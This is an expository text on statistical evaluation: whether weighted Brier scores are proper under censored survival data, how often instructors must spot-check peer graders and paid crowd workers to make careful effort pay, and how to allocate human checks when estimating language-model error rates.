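Researchers disagree about whether the weighted Brier score is proper, partly because they have analysed different versions of it. Rindt and colleagues conclude that it is not. Their proof concerns the common version with one pooled curve, which is proper if departures are unrelated to patients' features but can be improper otherwise. They blame the difficulty of estimating the weights, not the score itself.

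They recommend the log-likelihood instead, which needs no weights. A patient who dies at time T adds the logarithm of the probability density that the model gave to that time. A patient who leaves at time c adds the logarithm of the predicted probability of surviving beyond c. In the example of 100 patients, take a model in which all deaths before year five happen in the first year, with five-year survival s. Up to a constant, its log-likelihood is

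40 × log(1 − s) + 60 × log(s),

which is highest at s = 0.6. The 30 patients who left count as survivors up to year three, whereas the weighted Brier score ignores them and doubles the others.

Rindt and colleagues prove that the log-likelihood is proper if departures are independent of the time of death, given the features. In *Proper Scoring Rules for Survival Analysis* (2023), Hiroki Yanagisawa identifies a further assumption hidden in that proof. The log-likelihood is also hard to apply to many survival models, because they predict probabilities at a list of times and don't provide a density. In *When Are Scoring Rules Proper?* (2022), Zobolas, Sonabend and colleagues found that the length of this list can change the result considerably. In one simulation, keeping only 2% of the times lowered the apparent error of a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, from 3.07 to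 2.50. The models' ranking changed little as long as they all used the same times.

Zobolas and colleagues make a stronger claim against the weighted Brier score. They argue that it can reward predictions of survival that are too low even when G is known exactly and departures are completely independent of death. The problem is supposed to arise when some patients neither die nor leave. If ε is the probability of this and S(t) is true survival, their formula for the best prediction is

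[S(t) − ε/G(t)] / [1 − ε/G(t)].

The formula gives the wrong answer for the example of 100 patients if the 30 known to be alive after five years never die or leave, so that ε is 0.3. With S = 0.6 and G = 0.5, it gives a best prediction of zero, but scoring the patients directly gives 40s² + 60(1 − s)², which is lowest at s = 0.6. The derivation adds up only the patients who die or leave at some finite time, so it omits these 30, who are all of the known survivors. The bias disappears if the score includes them, as it should.

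Their simulations still give reason for caution about late horizons. When the study closed at a fixed date, wrong models beat the true one on average in 6.35% of simulations at the latest horizon, even with 10,000 patients in each sample. They set their latest horizon at the 90th percentile of observed times. If more than a tenth of patients are still in the study when it closes, that percentile is the closing date, and nobody can be observed surviving past it. This probably explains at least some of the failures.

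*Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data* answers most of the theoretical question. It starts from a score that counts a patient at five years only if they would have stayed in the study that long. Known survivors did stay that long, so they count fully. Nobody knows how long a patient who died in year one would have stayed, so the score weights that death by the chance that they would have stayed five years. In the example that chance is 0.5, so the 40 deaths count as 20. With the 30 known survivors, the best prediction is 30/50, again 0.6. Dividing all the weights by 0.5 gives the usual weighted Brier score, which therefore has the same best prediction.

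The proof shows that the true survival probability gets the best expected score if G is correct for each kind of patient and departures are independent of death given the features. No other prediction scores as well at times when such a patient could still be under observation. After the last such time, the data can't distinguish between predictions, so a study that follows everyone for at most two years can't test predictions of five-year survival.

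The weights must also be the same for every model being compared. In simulations with four patterns of departure, the scores with fixed weights ranked the true model first each time. Some of Yanagisawa's scores use weights based on the distribution of death times, and these scores are proper if the weights are correct. When the experimenters recalculated the weights from each model's own predictions, several of these scores ranked a false model above the true one. In one pattern, three of them ranked the true model last of five.

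Small samples remain a problem even when the weights are correct. Zobolas and colleagues also tested an integrated Brier score, which combines the scores at many times. With 10 patients per sample, false models beat the true one on average in 4.3% of simulations, compared with 0.03% for 100 patients. The log-likelihood had no such failures and separated similar models more clearly. Zobolas and colleagues recommend testing on at least 50 to 100 patients and ending the integrated score at about the 80th percentile of follow-up.

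### When the sickest patients leave

All of these methods fail if patients leave for unrecorded reasons that also affect survival. In the example, suppose the 30 patients who left in year three were sicker than the rest, and 20 of them died before year five. True survival is then 40%, but the study's records are the same and a forecast of 60% still gets the best weighted score. Without an assumption about those 30 patients, the records show only that five-year survival was between 30% and 60%.

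Lillelund, Qi and Greiner (2025), in *Overcoming Dependent Censoring in the Evaluation of Survival Models*, give the example of a cancer study that didn't record tumour grade. Patients with advanced tumours relapse and drop out sooner. A model of dropout could use the grade if it had been recorded. Since it wasn't, the paper proposes modelling the dependence between relapse and dropout directly with a copula, a function that combines two separate distributions into a joint one. A copula can express, for example, that early relapse tends to go with early dropout.

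Their method first uses the assumed copula to correct the survival curve. For a patient who left at time c, it then uses that curve to fill in the average event time among patients whose event comes after c. It calculates a Brier score from the recorded and filled-in times. Patients who left early get less weight, because their filled-in times are less certain.

To test this, Lillelund and colleagues fitted models to 12 real datasets and used them to generate new event and departure times, so they knew every true outcome. In most of the tests, they hid some of the features to create dependence. They then compared each estimated score with the integrated Brier score from the complete outcomes. With all the features available, the average error was 0.101 for the usual weighted score and 0.089 for the new one. With only a random quarter of the features, it was 0.114 and 0.096. The new score's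 errors were 12% to 16% smaller, which is useful, but they are still large for a score on which a constant prediction of 0.5 gets 0.25.

The new score was worse than the usual weighted score at choosing between models. Lillelund and colleagues counted how often each score identified at least two of the three best prediction methods out of five. Across all datasets, the usual score did so in 448 of 480 tests (93%) and the new one in 382 (80%). Picking three methods at random would succeed 70% of the time. On two datasets, one of hospital patients and one of employees, the new score succeeded in only 13 of 40 tests. A biased score can still rank models well if the bias affects all of them similarly.

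Filling in a single time also weakens the incentive to report honest probabilities. If a patient who left has a 60% chance of surviving five years and the filled-in time is seven years, the score counts them as certain to survive five years. Lillelund and colleagues prove that their estimate approaches the expected score based on these filled-in times, which differs from the expected score based on the true times.

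The method also depends on an assumption that the data can't confirm. Researchers see only whichever comes first for each patient, the event or the departure, so different kinds of dependence can produce identical records. Lillelund and colleagues assume shapes for the separate distributions of event and departure times, then choose the copula that best fits the data. If no copula fits better than independence, they assume independence. In simulations with a wrong copula, dependence still affected their score less than it affected the usual score. They recommend repeating the evaluation with several plausible copulas and strengths of dependence to see whether the comparison between models changes.

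## Spot checks in peer grading

An instructor can tell what grade an essay deserves by reading it, but the staff of a large course don't have time to read every essay. Many courses therefore ask students to grade each other's work. The instructor or a teaching assistant regrades some of the essays and scores the student graders on how well their grades match the staff's.

A proper scoring rule gives an honest report a better expected score than a lie, but a student who hasn't opened the essay can honestly report a guess. The forecaster in the earlier example reported 0.5 because an hour of research wasn't worth the effort with a one-in-twenty chance of being checked. To get careful grades, the instructor has to check often enough to make reading the essay worth the student's time.

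### The lowest check rate that makes effort pay

Suppose careful grading costs a student c, measured in marks, and raises their expected score by d if the instructor checks. The instructor checks with probability π and gives a fixed mark otherwise. The fixed mark is the same for careful and careless students, so effort changes a student's expected result by πd − c. It is worthwhile only if

π ≥ c/d.

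With c = 1 and d = 4, the instructor must check at least 25% of the essays. In a class of 200 students who each hand in one essay, that means regrading at least 50. Each regraded essay checks everyone who graded it, so assigning more graders per essay doesn't increase the number the instructor must regrade.

Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, derive this limit and measure d against the best score a student can get without effort, which can be high. Suppose 80% of essays are good and the rest bad, and that a careful student and a teaching assistant each judge an essay correctly 90% of the time. A student who calls every essay good without reading any will agree with the assistant 74% of the time, and a careful student will agree 82% of the time. If agreement earns a reward R, d is only 0.08R. Even if R is worth 25 times the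 effort, the instructor has to check half the essays, and if R is worth less than 12.5 times the effort, checking every essay isn't enough.

### Raising the stakes of each check

The instructor can check fewer essays by making each check count for more. Multiplying the scores by k multiplies d by k, so the lowest checking rate falls to c/(kd). To go from checking 25% of essays to 1%, the instructor multiplies the scores by 25. This is inverse-probability weighting with the same checking rate for everyone, and in theory it works at any rate above zero.

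Marks, however, have an upper limit. If reviewing counts for 10% of the course grade, a student can't receive 250% because one review happened to be checked. Zarkoob, Fu and Leyton-Brown (2019) point out in *Report-Sensitive Spot-Checking in Peer-Grading Systems* that in practice both the effort and the share of the grade are often fixed.

The instructor can still choose a scoring rule that gives a larger d over the same range of marks. Li and colleagues took up this problem because the usual rules had failed in peer grading. For someone who starts at 0.5, the best rule gives 1 point for a report on the correct side of 0.5, half a point for a report of exactly 0.5, and nothing for a report on the wrong side. Research that moves the forecaster to 0.9 or 0.1 raises the expected score from 0.5 to 0.9, a gain of 0.4. The gain under the Brier reward is 0.16, and Li and colleagues prove that it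 is never smaller than this when the best rule gives a gain of 0.4. If the research takes effort equivalent to 0.01 points, the lowest check rate falls from 6.25% under the Brier reward to 2.5% under the best rule, so one check in twenty is now enough.

Under the bet, a student who believes 0.9 gains nothing by reporting 0.9 instead of 0.6. Mixing in a little of a strictly proper rule fixes this and barely affects d, but the reward for precision is then very small.

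Larger gains are possible when a rubric has many items. Suppose it has ten yes-or-no items, and careful reading settles each one with probability 0.1 and otherwise leaves the student's probability at 0.5. If the instructor scores every item with the best single-item rule and takes the average, effort adds 0.05 to the student's expected score. If the student instead picks one item after reading and the instructor scores only that item, effort adds 0.33, because the student has a 65% chance of settling at least one item.

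Written comments may also make a check more informative. *ElicitationGPT* (2024) describes a method in which language models score students' written reviews against the instructor's reviews of the same work. The paper reports that these scores matched the instructor's assessments of the students' reviews better than scores based on numerical grades did. It also reports that the language-model scores tracked students' overall course grades more closely than the instructor's assessments did.

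### When the payer can't impose fines

Paid graders raise a different problem, because they can usually refuse to pay a fine. *Optimal Contracting with Costly State Verification, with an Application to Crowdsourcing* (Bohren and Kravitz, 2016) gives the example of a website that hires people to flag unacceptable images, which make up 5% of uploads. Looking at an image costs the worker 0.02. The site checks some answers by sending the same image to a second worker.

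If fines are possible, the site can pay 0.02 per image and fine a worker whose answer doesn't match the second worker's. If it checks 1% of images, the fine has to be about 40, or 2,000 times the pay.

Without fines, the site can pay only for answers that it checks and that match. At the same check rate, it pays 40 for a matching flag and about 2.1 for a matching approval. Workers then earn 0.04 per image on average, twice the cost of their effort, because a worker who guesses without looking can still expect 0.02. This average doesn't depend on the check rate, so the site can make checks as rare as it likes if it can afford the occasional large payment. It can lower the average almost to 0.02 per image by giving each worker ten images and paying only if all the answers match, since a guesser rarely gets all ten right.

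However, the site could save money by hiding that it had checked an answer. If workers can't rule this out, the site also has to pay for unchecked answers, and very rare checks are no longer the cheapest option. For single images, the best contract then costs about 0.10 per image.

Small differences in effort are especially expensive to reward. *High-Effort Crowds* (Zhang and Schoenebeck, 2023) gives an example in which full effort costs a worker $10 and earns an average score of 10, while 90% effort costs $9 and earns 9.9. The extra 0.1 points must raise the worker's pay by at least $1, so each point must be worth at least $10. At that rate, a worker who makes full effort receives an average of $100 for $10 of work. Subtracting 9 points before converting scores into money would reduce the average payment to $10, but a worker who scored below 9 would owe money.

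Zhang and Schoenebeck suggest paying by rank, which cost much less in their simulations than paying in proportion to scores. Like other contests, paying by rank can reward people for making their scores more variable. Adding random noise to everyone's score reduces this incentive but makes it more expensive to reward effort.

### Paying students to agree with each other

Peer prediction compares graders with each other to avoid the need for spot checks. The simplest version rewards two students when they give an essay the same grade, so they can do well by calling every essay good. Better versions subtract the rate at which the two students' grades agree on different essays. Students who call every essay good then earn nothing, because their grades agree just as often on different essays as on the same one.

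Gao and colleagues found a weakness that this correction doesn't remove. Students can base their grades on an essay's length and layout, which they can see at a glance. Suppose half the essays are good, half have a neat layout, and quality and layout are unrelated. Careful students are again right 90% of the time, and the scheme multiplies the corrected agreement rate by 12.5.

| | Careful students | Students who grade the layout |
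|---|---|---|
| Agreement on the same essay | 0.82 | 1 |
| Agreement on different essays | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Payment per essay | 4 | 6.25 |
| Cost of effort | 1 | 0 |
| Net gain | 3 | 6.25 |

Careful grading is an equilibrium here, because a student whose classmates all grade carefully does best by grading carefully too. But grading the layout is also an equilibrium, and everyone is better off in it. Gao and colleagues prove that no scheme based only on students' reports can rule this out in every setting, unless its designer knows in advance how the informative judgements are distributed.

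Suppose the instructor adds checks that use the same formula to compare students' grades with those of an assistant who is also right 90% of the time. A check pays careful students 4 on average and students who grade the layout nothing, so d = 4, while c = 1. With a fixed payment for unchecked essays, checking 25% of the essays is again enough. If the instructor uses peer prediction for the unchecked essays instead, students who grade the layout expect 6.25 × (1 − π), and careful students still expect 3 after subtracting c. Grading the layout remains the better choice until the instructor checks 52% of the essays.

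The general theorem has the same form. It assumes that if careful grading took no effort and nobody checked, grading by the easily observed feature would be an equilibrium that left every student at least as well off as honest grading, and some better off. Peer prediction then needs at least as many checks as plain spot-checking to make honest grading the equilibrium that students prefer. Plain checks also give a stronger guarantee, because they make careful grading each student's best choice whatever classmates do, whereas peer prediction has to make students prefer honest grading to agreeing on that feature.

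Gao and colleagues show that peer-prediction schemes from a dozen papers meet the condition if the easily observed feature splits essays evenly among the possible grades. They also assume that points for different essays add up, that the instructor doesn't mind how many points students receive, and that the chance of a check doesn't depend on the grades.

Experiments on whether people exploit peer prediction have had mixed results. *Incentivizing Evaluation with Peer Prediction and Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2020) cites three studies in which people reported truthfully and one in which they coordinated on uninformative answers. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown also used plain spot checks in a large class over three years, and report that these worked well.

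### How many checks a peer-based scheme replaces

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Spot Check Equivalence*, dispute the conclusion that peer prediction makes things worse. They rate a peer-based scheme by the share of tasks that plain spot-checking would have to cover to motivate people equally well. A rating of 0.5 means the scheme motivates people as well as spot-checking half the tasks.

The simulation had 50 workers and 500 tasks, each with four possible answers. Each worker did 50 tasks, and each task went to five workers. Fully diligent workers were right between 67% and 87% of the time, depending on the correct answer. These rates came from real data from an online labelling job. Workers who made no effort guessed at random. Each worker's pay depended on how many other workers they outscored.

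When the target effort level was 0.6 on a 0-to-1 scale, two schemes that pay for agreement did better than checking 60% of tasks. Checking that share of 500 tasks would take 300 expert answers. Three schemes based on the statistical relationship between workers' answers did slightly worse than checking 50% of tasks. These three improved when each worker did more tasks, while the agreement schemes stayed about the same. All the schemes were much less useful when effort was low, because comparing careless workers' answers reveals little.

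Xu and colleagues give three reasons why their result differs from Gao's. Paying by rank motivates people more cheaply than adding up payments for each task. Gao and colleagues hold the payments fixed, but raising them could make the required check rate as low as the payer likes. Most importantly, Gao's careless graders all see the same feature, which takes little effort to notice, while the simulated workers guess independently. Gao's condition already gives a peer-based scheme a rating of zero, so Xu and colleagues find it unsurprising that adding one doesn't help.

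They accept that the criticism is still serious wherever people share an easy shortcut, such as judging a chatbot's answer by how authoritative it sounds. Their simulated workers report whatever they see and so never coordinate. Gao's model therefore seems closer to essay grading, where every grader can see an essay's length and layout. The simulations are a better guide to tasks in which careless people make unrelated mistakes.

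### Choosing what to regrade from the grades

An instructor can also reduce the work by letting the chance of a check depend on the grades students submit. Zarkoob and colleagues studied this for two possible grades, with a reward R for agreeing with the assistant and nothing for an unchecked report. In the earlier course, 80% of essays are good, everyone who reads carefully is right 90% of the time, and R is worth 25 times as much to a student as avoiding the effort of careful reading.

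| | Same rate for every report | Rate depends on the report |
|---|---|---|
| Check on a student who says "good" | 50% | 10% |
| Check on a student who says "bad" | 50% | 29% |
| Essays regraded, three graders each | 50% | 18% |
| Essays regraded, ten graders each | 50% | 24% |

The second scheme takes more work when there are more graders, because it becomes more likely that at least one of them says "bad". It also works with smaller rewards, since R has to be only about 7.2 times the cost of effort instead of 12.5. But if students say "good" and "bad" equally often, the two schemes are identical.

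When checks depend on reports, students may choose a grade for its effect on the chance of a check. Decision markets deal with this by weighting the scores. Zarkoob and colleagues leave the scores unweighted and set the check rates for "good" and "bad" reports so that neither lazy answer does better than careful grading. A student who always says "good" usually agrees with the assistant but is seldom checked, while one who always says "bad" is checked more often but seldom agrees. If the effort of careful grading counts as 1, both expect a reward of 1.88. A careful student expects 2.88, which is also 1.88 after subtracting effort, so slightly higher check rates make careful grading strictly best. A student who has read an essay and thinks it is good also does better to say so, because the chance of a check that ends in agreement is 8.9% for "good" and 3.5% for "bad".

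The chance that a student is checked depends only on the grade that student gave, so classmates can't affect it. To keep it that way, the instructor sometimes has to ignore a grade that the assistant has already produced. If two students say "good" and one says "bad", the assistant regrades the essay 29% of the time, but each student who said "good" should count as checked only 10% of the time. Zarkoob and colleagues prove that using the assistant's grade to check every student who graded the essay increases the total work needed to keep students careful.

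The best rates also depend on what unchecked students receive. If they got the full reward, a check could only lower their marks. The same calculation would then give a 29% chance of a check for "good" and 10% for "bad", and the assistant would regrade about 26% of essays with three graders each.

An instructor who wants to measure accuracy still needs weights, as with the flagged cases earlier. Under the scheme in the table, careful students agree with the assistant in 77% of checked reports but would agree in 82% of all reports.

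To set the rates, the instructor has to know how common good essays are and how accurate the graders are. Zarkoob and colleagues extend the result to students who differ in accuracy and in how burdensome they find the effort, but they still allow only two grades. With a finer scale, an instructor would probably want to give partial credit for near misses, and Zarkoob and colleagues expect this case to need a different kind of proof.

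## Human checks on a sample of language-model outputs

An instructor who regrades essays can also measure how accurate the student graders are. A company that uses a language model often checks outputs only to measure how often the model's answers are wrong, or the mean Brier score of its forecasts, and it can pay experts to check only a few hundred outputs. The outputs already exist when the company picks which ones to check, so the choice can't change them. Weighting makes the estimate correct on average for any known, positive check rates, but the rates determine how far a single estimate is likely to be from the truth.

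### The noise in a weighted average

Let S be an output's score, for example 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, and let μ be the average score. Each output contributes A × S/π(X) to the estimate, which is zero if nobody checks it. These contributions average μ, by the weighting identity. Their mean square is

E[A × S²/π(X)²] = E[S²/π(X)],

because A averages π(X) and cancels one of the two factors below the line. The variance of one contribution is this mean square minus μ², and averaging over n independent outputs divides it by n:

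variance = (E[S²/π(X)] − μ²)/n.

The standard error is the square root of the variance. The estimate falls within two standard errors of the truth about 95% of the time.

Suppose a model has given 10,000 answers, 10% of them are wrong, and experts can check about 500. If each answer has a 5% chance of being checked, the estimated error rate has a variance of (0.1/0.05 − 0.01)/10,000 and a standard error of 0.0141. The estimate would typically be within about 2.8 percentage points of the true 10%.

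### Where the checks should go

Now suppose a filter flags a tenth of the answers, and 70% of the flagged answers are wrong. The flagged answers then include 700 of the 1,000 errors. The other 300 are among the 9,000 unflagged answers, so 3.3% of those are wrong.

The check rates affect the variance only through E[S²/π(X)]. Write m(X) for the average of S² among outputs with the same visible features. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, a standard result about averages of products, gives

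E[m(X)/π(X)] × E[π(X)] ≥ (E[√m(X)])²,

with equality only if π(X) is proportional to √m(X). The budget fixes E[π(X)], so the best check rate is proportional to the root mean square of the score given the visible features, as long as no rate comes out above 1. Survey statisticians call this kind of rule Neyman allocation.

Errors are 21 times as common among flagged answers, but the best check rate is proportional to the square root of the error rate, so it is only 4.6 times as high for flagged answers (16.9%) as for the rest (3.7%). Checking at these rates lowers the standard error to 0.0110. With uniform checks, the company would need 813 checks to reach the same standard error.

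A bad sampling rule can lose far more precision than a good one gains. Suppose the company thinks the flagged answers are the safest and checks 0.5% of them, against 5.5% of the rest. It still pays for 500 checks and the estimate is correct on average, but the standard error is 3.8 percentage points, as large as with 69 uniform checks. Experts see only about five flagged answers, and each error among them counts 200 times, adding 2 points to the estimated error rate. In 3% of samples, they find no errors among the flagged answers. The company then gets an estimate of about 3%, with an apparent standard error of 0.7 points, and can't tell from the checked answers that most of the errors are missing.

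### A proxy for every output

Plain weighting also estimates the share of right answers less precisely than the share of wrong ones, even though each is 1 minus the other. If the company sets S to 1 for right answers, the standard error under uniform checks is 0.041, about three times as large as for wrong answers, because the number of checks varies by chance. If experts happen to check 520 answers instead of 500, the weights add up to 4% too much, which typically adds 3.6 points to an accuracy of 90% but only 0.4 points to an error rate of 10%. The best checking rates also reverse, with more checks for unflagged answers because those are mostly right.

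Subtracting a good guess before weighting removes most of this noise. Let f(X) be a proxy that is available for every output, such as another language model's estimate of the chance that an answer is wrong. Augmented weighting replaces each output's contribution with

f(X) + A × (S − f(X))/π(X).

An unchecked output contributes only the proxy, while a checked one contributes the proxy plus the difference between S and the proxy, divided by π(X). A/π(X) averages to 1 over the random draw, so the two proxy terms cancel and leave S.

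The estimate is therefore correct on average no matter how poor the proxy is. If a judge model marks every answer wrong, the estimate starts at 100% and the human checks lower it by 90 percentage points on average. A poor proxy makes the estimate less precise, and in this case the standard error is again 0.041.

Medical statisticians developed this estimator in the 1990s for studies with missing data. Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, combine it with a machine learning model that both predicts the labels and guides the choice of what to check. The variance is

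(Var(S) + E[(S − f(X))² × (1/π(X) − 1)])/n.

The proxy's error now replaces the score, so the best check rate is proportional to the proxy's root mean square error given the visible features. Answers that are always wrong need few checks if the proxy reliably identifies them as wrong.

In the example, even a simple proxy helps. It assigns each flagged answer a 70% chance of being wrong and each unflagged answer a 3.3% chance.

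| Check rate, flagged | Check rate, unflagged | Standard error, plain weighting | Standard error with the proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.0141 | 0.0102 |
| 16.9% | 3.7% | 0.0110 | 0.0098 |
| 11.0% | 4.3% | 0.0115 | 0.0095 |
| 0.5% | 5.5% | 0.0381 | 0.0218 |

Using the proxy with uniform checks gives a lower standard error than using the best possible checking rates without the proxy. Adding the best rates for this proxy, in the third row, lowers the standard error only a little more. The company wouldn't know the 70% and 3.3% in advance, but it can get nearly the same precision by averaging the checks separately for flagged and unflagged answers, then weighting the two averages by group size.

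### What choosing the checks adds

Zrnic and Candès tested their method on a Pew Research Center survey taken after the 2020 US election. A model predicted from people's backgrounds whether they approved of Joe Biden's political messaging, and the method mostly sampled the people whose answers were hardest to predict. It needed over 85% fewer answers than an ordinary random sample to reach the same precision, and about 25% fewer than uniform sampling that used the same predictions.

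If an ordinary sample needed 1,000 answers, using the model's predictions would reduce that to about 200, and also choosing whom to ask would reduce it to about 150. These totals exclude the answers from the other half of the survey, which were used to train the model. A company without past labels would see a smaller reduction.

Gligorić, Zrnic and colleagues (2024), in *Can Unconfident LLM Annotations Be Used for Confident Conclusions?*, applied the idea to texts labelled by GPT-4o, a language model. Their method, confidence-driven inference, asks the model how confident it is in each label. As human labels come in, the method estimates how stated confidence relates to the model's squared error, and sets the check rate proportional to the square root of the predicted squared error. It also multiplies the proxy by a number between 0 and 1, chosen to minimise the variance of the estimate,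 which reduces or removes the influence of a poor proxy.

The test covered five quantities, with about 500 human labels each. The gains below compare the method with using human labels alone, so a gain of 30% means that 500 labels were as useful as 650 used alone. The last column gives the share of intervals that contained the right value when the model's labels were treated as true, against a target of 90%.

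| Quantity | Gain, confidence-driven | Gain, uniform checks | Correct intervals, model labels alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of hedging on politeness | 30% | −17% | 52% |
| Effect of "we" and "us" on politeness | 319% | −8% | 69% |
| Stance on global warming and affirming words | 103% | 14% | 0% |
| Share of left-leaning articles | 30% | 21% | 2% |
| Share of right-leaning articles | 64% | 61% | 90% |

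The third row shows the risk of relying on the model alone. GPT-4o agreed with human labels more closely on this task than on the other two, yet its labels gave the wrong direction for the relationship. Intervals from confidence-driven inference contained the right value at least 91% of the time for every quantity.

The comparison with uniform checks is less clear. The uniform version also had to use the proxy at full strength, so some of the difference may come from adjusting the proxy and not from choosing the checks. In the last two rows, which are simple averages like an error rate, the differences are small compared with the variation between trials.

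A simple calculation suggests that choosing which outputs to check saves a lot of checking only if the proxy can identify many outputs that are almost certain to be right or almost certain to be wrong. If the proxy gives the correct probability p of an error, its root mean square error is √(p(1 − p)). This is 0.5 for a 50% chance, 0.3 for a 10% chance and 0.1 for a 1% chance. An answer with a 10% chance of being wrong should therefore be checked 60% as often as one with a 50% chance.

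Sfyraki and Wang (2026), in *Revisiting Active Sequential Prediction-Powered Mean Estimation*, reran Zrnic and Candès's code on the Pew survey, using the version in which outputs arrive one at a time and the model keeps learning. That version normally gives equal weight to uniform sampling rates and rates based on the model's uncertainty. Fully uniform rates produced slightly narrower intervals than this mixture. On two other real datasets and a synthetic one, uniform rates did about as well as the mixture and often better.

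They also prove that a rule that learns from past outputs but ignores the features of the current one should move towards a constant rate set by the budget. The theorem doesn't cover rules that use those features, so it doesn't show that the features are useless. The evidence against using them comes from the experiments, whose results probably reflect both unreliable measures of uncertainty and the small gains available.

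Other results are more favourable but still moderate. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) reports that using a second model to choose test questions lowered the mean squared error by up to 28% compared with uniform sampling. Uniform sampling would need up to 39% more checks to achieve the same reduction. The gains were largest when there were few checks.

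### When the model is confident and wrong

For yes-or-no labels, the mean square error of the model's answer is its chance of being wrong, and the best rate of checking is proportional to the square root of that chance. If the model is right exactly as often as it claims, answers with a stated confidence of 80% should therefore be checked about 4.5 times as often as those with 99%. Checking in proportion to the model's stated doubt would make the ratio 20, which is too high.

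The rule does worse when the model is overconfident. Suppose the model is wrong 10% of the time when it states 99% and 20% of the time when it states 80%. The best checking rates for these two groups then differ by a factor of 1.4. The rule checks too few of the confident answers and gives a very large weight to each error found among them.

In *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (Li, Zrnic and Candès, 2025), the shortcut often gave wide intervals when used with GPT-4o's labels on three text-labelling tasks, including estimating the share of headlines with misinformation. In the Pew survey, checks based on uncertainty also did worse than uniform checks when the prediction model was trained on only a small dataset.

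The remedy is to blend the proposed rates geometrically with uniform ones. The method raises the proposed rate to the power 1 − ρ, multiplies it by the uniform rate to the power ρ, and rescales the result to fit the budget. The estimated variance for each ρ depends on guesses about where the proxy errs, so the method allows for a certain amount of error in those guesses and picks the ρ with the lowest estimated variance in the worst case. With few human labels, ρ is high and the rates are almost uniform. As labels accumulate, the rates move towards the proposed ones.

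In these tests, the blend was essentially never worse than either uniform checks or the original rule, and sometimes much better than both. The theoretical guarantee holds for large samples in which the method finds the best blend. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the results are sensitive to how much error the method allows for. A geometric blend also leaves a proposed rate of zero unchanged, because zero to any positive power is zero. The shortcut gives a rate of zero to outputs with a stated confidence of 100%, so these outputs need a separate minimum rate.

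### Minimum rates and clipped weights

The simplest safeguard is to choose a fixed share of the checks uniformly at random. If half the checks in the example are chosen this way, no checking rate can fall below 2.5%, so no check can count more than 40 times. With plain weighting, this affects the good and bad rules as follows.

| Rule | Standard error | Standard error if half the checks are uniform |
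|---|---|---|
| 16.9% flagged, 3.7% unflagged | 0.0110 | 0.0115 |
| 0.5% flagged, 5.5% unflagged | 0.0381 | 0.0176 |

This safeguard makes the good rule only slightly worse and more than halves the standard error of the bad one. Zrnic and Candès also use one half as the default share when they have no past data to set it.

An explicit minimum rate, like the 5% floor in the earlier example of confident forecasts, limits the weights in the same way. Neither safeguard causes bias, because the company changes the actual chance of a check and then divides by the new chance.

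Clipping leaves the rates alone and cuts the weights. If no weight may exceed c, an output with a check rate below 1/c contributes only cπ(X) × S on average instead of S. The bias is therefore

−E[S × max(0, 1 − cπ(X))].

Capping the bad rule's weights at 50 makes each error found among flagged answers count 50 times instead of the correct 200, so these errors add 1.75 points to the estimated error rate instead of 7. The estimate then averages 4.75% instead of 10%. Its standard error falls from 0.038 to 0.012, so the estimate looks much more trustworthy even though it is wrong by more than 5 points on average. Checking more outputs at the same sampling rates reduces the standard error further but leaves the bias unchanged.

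A milder cap can help a little. The best cap here, about 156, lowers the typical total error (bias and noise combined) from 0.038 to 0.034. But to find that cap, the company would need to know the error rates it is trying to estimate.

With augmented weighting, clipping shrinks only the correction to the proxy. If the proxy is right on average for the affected outputs, clipping causes no bias. If the proxy gives flagged answers a 50% chance of error when the true figure is 70%, capping the weights at 50 makes the estimate 1.5 percentage points too low.

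A company that sets its own check rates can raise the low ones instead of clipping large weights, an option that researchers who study patient survival may not have.

### Stopping when the estimate is precise enough

A company may want to look at the results after every few checks and stop as soon as it knows enough. Ordinary 95% intervals are unreliable when used this way. Each one has a 5% chance of missing the true value, and someone who looks many times has more chances to stop when the interval is wrong.

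*Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) constructs intervals that remain valid no matter when checking stops. Each possible value of the average has an imaginary gambler, who starts with $1 and bets against that value as outputs arrive. Bets against the true value are fair, so that gambler has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching $20. The method rules out each value whose gambler has reached $20, so it has at least a 95% chance of never ruling out the true value.

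The method needs a minimum check rate because the bets depend on weighted scores, and a single heavily weighted result could otherwise make a gambler lose more money than they have. Above the minimum, the method sets check rates in proportion to the standard deviation of the human label, as predicted from earlier checks.

One test measured how often a language model agreed with human preferences between pairs of chatbot answers. The true rate was about 62%, and three cheaper models served as proxies. The method needed about 870 human labels to narrow the interval to 10 points, while the best competing method needed about 1,100. The corresponding numbers were 483 and 566 for the average political leaning of news articles, and 616 and 742 for the share of misinformation in headlines.

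Being free to stop at any time requires more labels or a wider interval. With the number of labels fixed in advance, a simple random sample of about 360 would give an ordinary 95% interval of the same width for the 62% figure, without any proxy. In simulations by Gao and colleagues with about 2,000 labels, the interval was 0.054 wide if it had to be valid at every moment and 0.034 if it had to be valid only at the end. A company that can commit to a number of checks in advance should probably do so.

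The simulations also compared ways of choosing which outputs humans check. Sampling rates based on the predicted standard deviation of the human label required 10% fewer labels than uniform rates. Rates based on how undecided the judge models were did no better than uniform ones, and rates based on how much the judges disagreed did markedly worse. Judges can all confidently make the same mistake, so the method uses human labels to learn where the uncertainty lies.

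The check rates that best estimate an average may not be the best ones if the company only has to decide whether a model update made things worse. Zhou, Xie and Liu (2026), in *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates*, note that Neyman allocation rarely checks prompts about which the judge is confident. They derive a rule that gathers evidence fastest, with check rates at least proportional to how far an outcome could fall below the prediction. That gap can be large when the prediction is high, even if the judge is confident. In simulations and on two real datasets, their method needed fewer labels than the alternatives to reach a decision.

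### When one average is not enough

Sampling rates that reduce the error for one group can increase the average error across groups. In *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks*, Mehrotra, Visokay and Gligorić (2026) estimated how polite different age groups found the same kinds of statements. GPT-5.2's ratings were least accurate for people aged 50 and over, so the method allocated more of the human ratings to that group, on average 12.2 instead of 9.2. The group's average error fell from 13.6 percentage points under uniform sampling to 11.2, but the average over all three age groups rose from 6.4 to 7.1.

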